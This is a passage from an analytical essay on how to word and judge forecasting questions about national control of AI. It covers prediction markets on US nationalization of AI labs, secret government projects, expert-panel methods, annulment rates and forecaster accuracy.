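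Other gaps are harder to explain by wording. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* requires only "ownership or control", which should be easier to satisfy than hard nationalization, yet it traded at 23% when the hard version traded at 47%. The hard version runs for one more year and covers more companies. If the extra year explained the whole gap, traders would have put the chance of nationalization in 2029 at 31% if it had not already happened (24 / 77), compared with about 8% a year before then. More likely, the nine traders on one page had different opinions from the nine on the other.

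The market that counts the Defense Production Act is odd for the same reason. Governments use the Act far more often than they nationalize companies, so this market should have had a much higher price than the one that excludes contractor-like relations. Both were at 31% on 31 January 2025. The Defense Production Act market covers only OpenAI, which would lower its price, but the other market had just three traders. Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?*, with 68 traders, gives a better idea of how likely such an order seemed once there was a real dispute. In late March, the price for the Act being used to compel Anthropic by July 2026 was 13%.

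Signs of thin trading also appear when the wording stays the same. On Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), which uses the same list of companies and the same two categories, two forecasters gave OpenAI a 25% chance of soft nationalization, compared with 49% on Manifold in September 2025. In Carlini's market, the price for a project by 2026 fell from 34% to 8% between July 2025 and April 2026, but the prices for 2028, 2029 and 2030 did not change, probably because nobody had traded those later dates. Taken literally, the prices would mean that traders had raised the chance of a project between 2026 and 2030, if none had come earlier, from 65% (43 / 66) to 75% (69 / 92).

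Real money doesn't solve this by itself. A Kalshi contract on whether the US government will take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030 was at 40% on 7 June 2026, with only 419 contracts traded. Octagon AI recorded that it fell nine points on 16 April and rose nine points two days later, with no event to explain either move. On 19 June, Manifold's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* (2023) was at 65%. Nationalizing a company almost always brings operational control of it, so the wording alone would suggest a higher probability on Kalshi. The difference may be partly because Manifold's market runs a year longer, and partly because traders reacted to the June order against Anthropic, which came between the two readings.

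Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* deserves the most weight because it has the most traders and the most careful examples of what would count. Seizing or copying OpenAI's technology would count, as would shutting the company down or consistently pressuring its chief executive into following government objectives, but a special contract would not. The market's probability fell from 37% in November 2024 to 21% in February 2026. The question covers only OpenAI, so the chance that the government takes over at least one leading developer should be higher.

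### When governments keep secrets

All of these rules depend on information that a government might hide. Kalshi's terms for stakes in companies exclude leaks unless one of its listed sources has confirmed them, and Manifold's soft and hard markets resolve as no if the facts are still unclear 30 days after the deadline. A secret takeover would therefore count as no takeover, so readers who treat the market price as the chance of a takeover will underestimate that chance.

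*AI safety forecasting questions* proposes a resolution council, a panel that settles a question by its best estimate when no source provides the answer. One of its three-star questions is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. According to the document, the answer will be hard to find because China mixes state and private business and its government probably won't publish the figure. The council would have to judge which spending is the government's and then estimate a total.

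A council helps only if its members will know more than the forecasters did. *AI safety forecasting questions* makes this point about how much extinction risk comes from the first very large training runs, a question on which a council might have no more information than anyone else. But a council judging Chinese spending could use years of later budgets, company accounts and defectors' reports.

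The writer also has to decide what happens when the council is unsure. Suppose its members think there is a 40% chance that a secret project exists. If the rule is "more likely than not", the question resolves as no, and a forecaster who said 5% gets a better score than one who said 40%. If the question resolves to 40% instead, the second forecaster does better. Resolving to a probability is fairer when the truth is unknown, but forecasters are then predicting the council's opinion, including any biases its members share.

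A second remedy is to ask about signs that a government can't easily hide, such as a large new data centre, unusual orders for chips, or well-known researchers who stop publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

Forecasters can calculate how much a sign like this should change their minds. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that China has a secret project. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that senior researchers at three named companies would stop publishing if the project existed, and a 15% chance that they would stop if it didn't. If they stop, her estimate should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.105), or about 63%. If they continue, it should fall to about 17%. The question of whether they stop publishing is useful because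 anyone can settle it and the answer would change her estimate a lot.

Signs can also become less reliable once officials know that outsiders are watching them. For example, a government could tell researchers on a secret project to keep publishing minor papers. The answers to questions about electricity and buildings are harder to fake, although they can't show who is using a data centre.

### Predicting what experts will say

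A third remedy is to ask people what experts will believe on a later date. The answer will be available even if the underlying fact is not, so organisers can reward accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method in its expert panel. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

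The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a share of votes is different from a probability. A model that predicts a presidential candidate will win 55% of the vote might give that candidate an 80% or 90% chance of winning. Similarly, if forecasters thought a volcano had a 49% chance of erupting by 2050, their most likely prediction would be that almost no volcanologists will say it has erupted.

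Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the method. He argued that the institute could present the answers as the probability that reality best matches a scenario, because it was using a recognised technique in which later opinion stands in for the truth. He added that the method let the institute offer incentives. But he agreed that the report should explain this reasoning and say "best matching". In December 2025, after further criticism from the blogger titotal, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

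The correction matters for national questions because opinion about which country leads could be nearly unanimous. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that China will clearly lead in 2030 and a 60% chance that it clearly won't. She expects 95% of the panel to say that China leads in the first case and 5% to say so in the second. The average share she expects is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 5% = 41%, close to her probability, but the most likely share is 5%. If some panelists answer with the average and others with the most likely share, nobody can recover their probabilities from the answers.

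Organisers can avoid the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will say China leads, or that one panelist picked at random will say so. Either answer is a probability, but it is still about the panel's opinion. If the whole panel underestimated a secret Chinese project, a forecaster who expected that mistake would score well by predicting it.

Bouchard also objected that the scenarios didn't include one with very little progress. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day. Murphy replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. A question that offered only "the United States leads narrowly" and "China leads" would similarly push people towards predicting a close race, so a list of national scenarios should include a large lead for each country and a lead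 for neither.

### How often questions fail, and how accurate forecasters are

Some questions turn out to be unanswerable despite careful wording, and the platform then annuls them, so nobody receives a score. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8% in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The estimated rate for their own system, in which AI agents write questions and other agents check them, was about 4%.

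That estimate comes from 100 questions that a human expert checked, three of which needed annulling. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of data for one, and the sources named in the other two had never published the figures needed. The uncertainty range runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. Bosse and colleagues were also evaluating their own product, and all the questions resolved within about three months, which gave sources little time to disappear.

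Only 1,499 of the 14,073 questions the agents drafted passed both the checks for quality, ambiguity and ease of resolution and a search for duplicates. An expert needed 13 minutes on average to resolve one question by hand. Automatic resolution was wrong about 5% of the time, partly because the AI agents tended to take search results at face value when they should have annulled the question.

Conditional questions more often end without an answer, by design, because a platform cancels them when the condition isn't met. In Manifold's *If the first non-US frontier AI lab is in Europe*, traders forecast whether that lab would be in France. The probability was 42% when the market was cancelled, probably because a Chinese lab came first.

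The record of national AI questions is short. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as yes, but the three best-documented questions about Chinese developers all resolved as yes. Forecasters gave RAND's question a 30% chance of resolving as yes, and Metaculus gave the one about a frontier Chinese model 81%. The Brier scores for those two forecasts are 0.49 and 0.04. Their average is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% both times. Two questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but they give no sign that forecasters have overestimated China.

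Bosse and colleagues note that it takes many questions to tell a good forecast from a slightly worse one. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's average Brier score will be better by only 0.01, and luck on a single question shifts the difference by about nine times that amount. It would take roughly 340 independent questions to be fairly sure who was better. Platforms have settled perhaps a few dozen national questions about AI, and many of those depend on the same companies.

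There is much more evidence on ordinary geopolitics, where superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolve within about a year. AI systems are now also fairly good at short-term geopolitical questions. Nearly a quarter of the questions in Bosse and colleagues' set were about international security, Gaza or Iran, and the best AI forecaster had a Brier score of 0.134 across the whole set. Forecasting 29% for every question, the share that resolved as yes, would have scored about 0.21.

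Forecasts of AI progress have been less reliable. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. National questions about AI involve both politics and AI progress, so a forecaster who understands Chinese politics well can still be wrong about which country leads if she underestimates how fast AI will progress.

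### Forecasts ten years ahead

Nobody has a tested record on AI questions that take ten years to resolve. Philip Tetlock found in his earlier work that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined towards chance about five years ahead. A forecast of which country will lead in 2036 therefore has much less evidence behind it than one for 2027, even if the same people make both.

The wording of a distant question can also matter more than the forecasters' knowledge. Bouchard cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for general AI moved by 69 years when the question referred to occupations instead of tasks, although Murphy doubts that the two questions meant the same thing. In another survey, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. Murphy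 attributes this gap to very small probabilities being especially hard to measure. That problem affects many questions about catastrophes, but it is less of a concern when asking whether China will lead.

A ten-year question also needs a source that will last ten years. If a leaderboard has a 10% chance each year of closing or changing beyond recognition, it has a 35% chance of lasting that long (0.9¹⁰). A panel is a safer final judge than any website if the rules explain how to replace members who leave.

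Because of these limits, a single probability for 2036 is most useful as a summary of someone's current reasoning. Forecasters can make that reasoning easier to check by adding a question for each year that uses the same definitions. Someone who gives China a 40% chance of leading in 2036 should be able to say how far behind she expects China to be at the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029. If the gap is twice as large as she predicted in the first two years, she can lower the 40% long before the 2036 question resolves.
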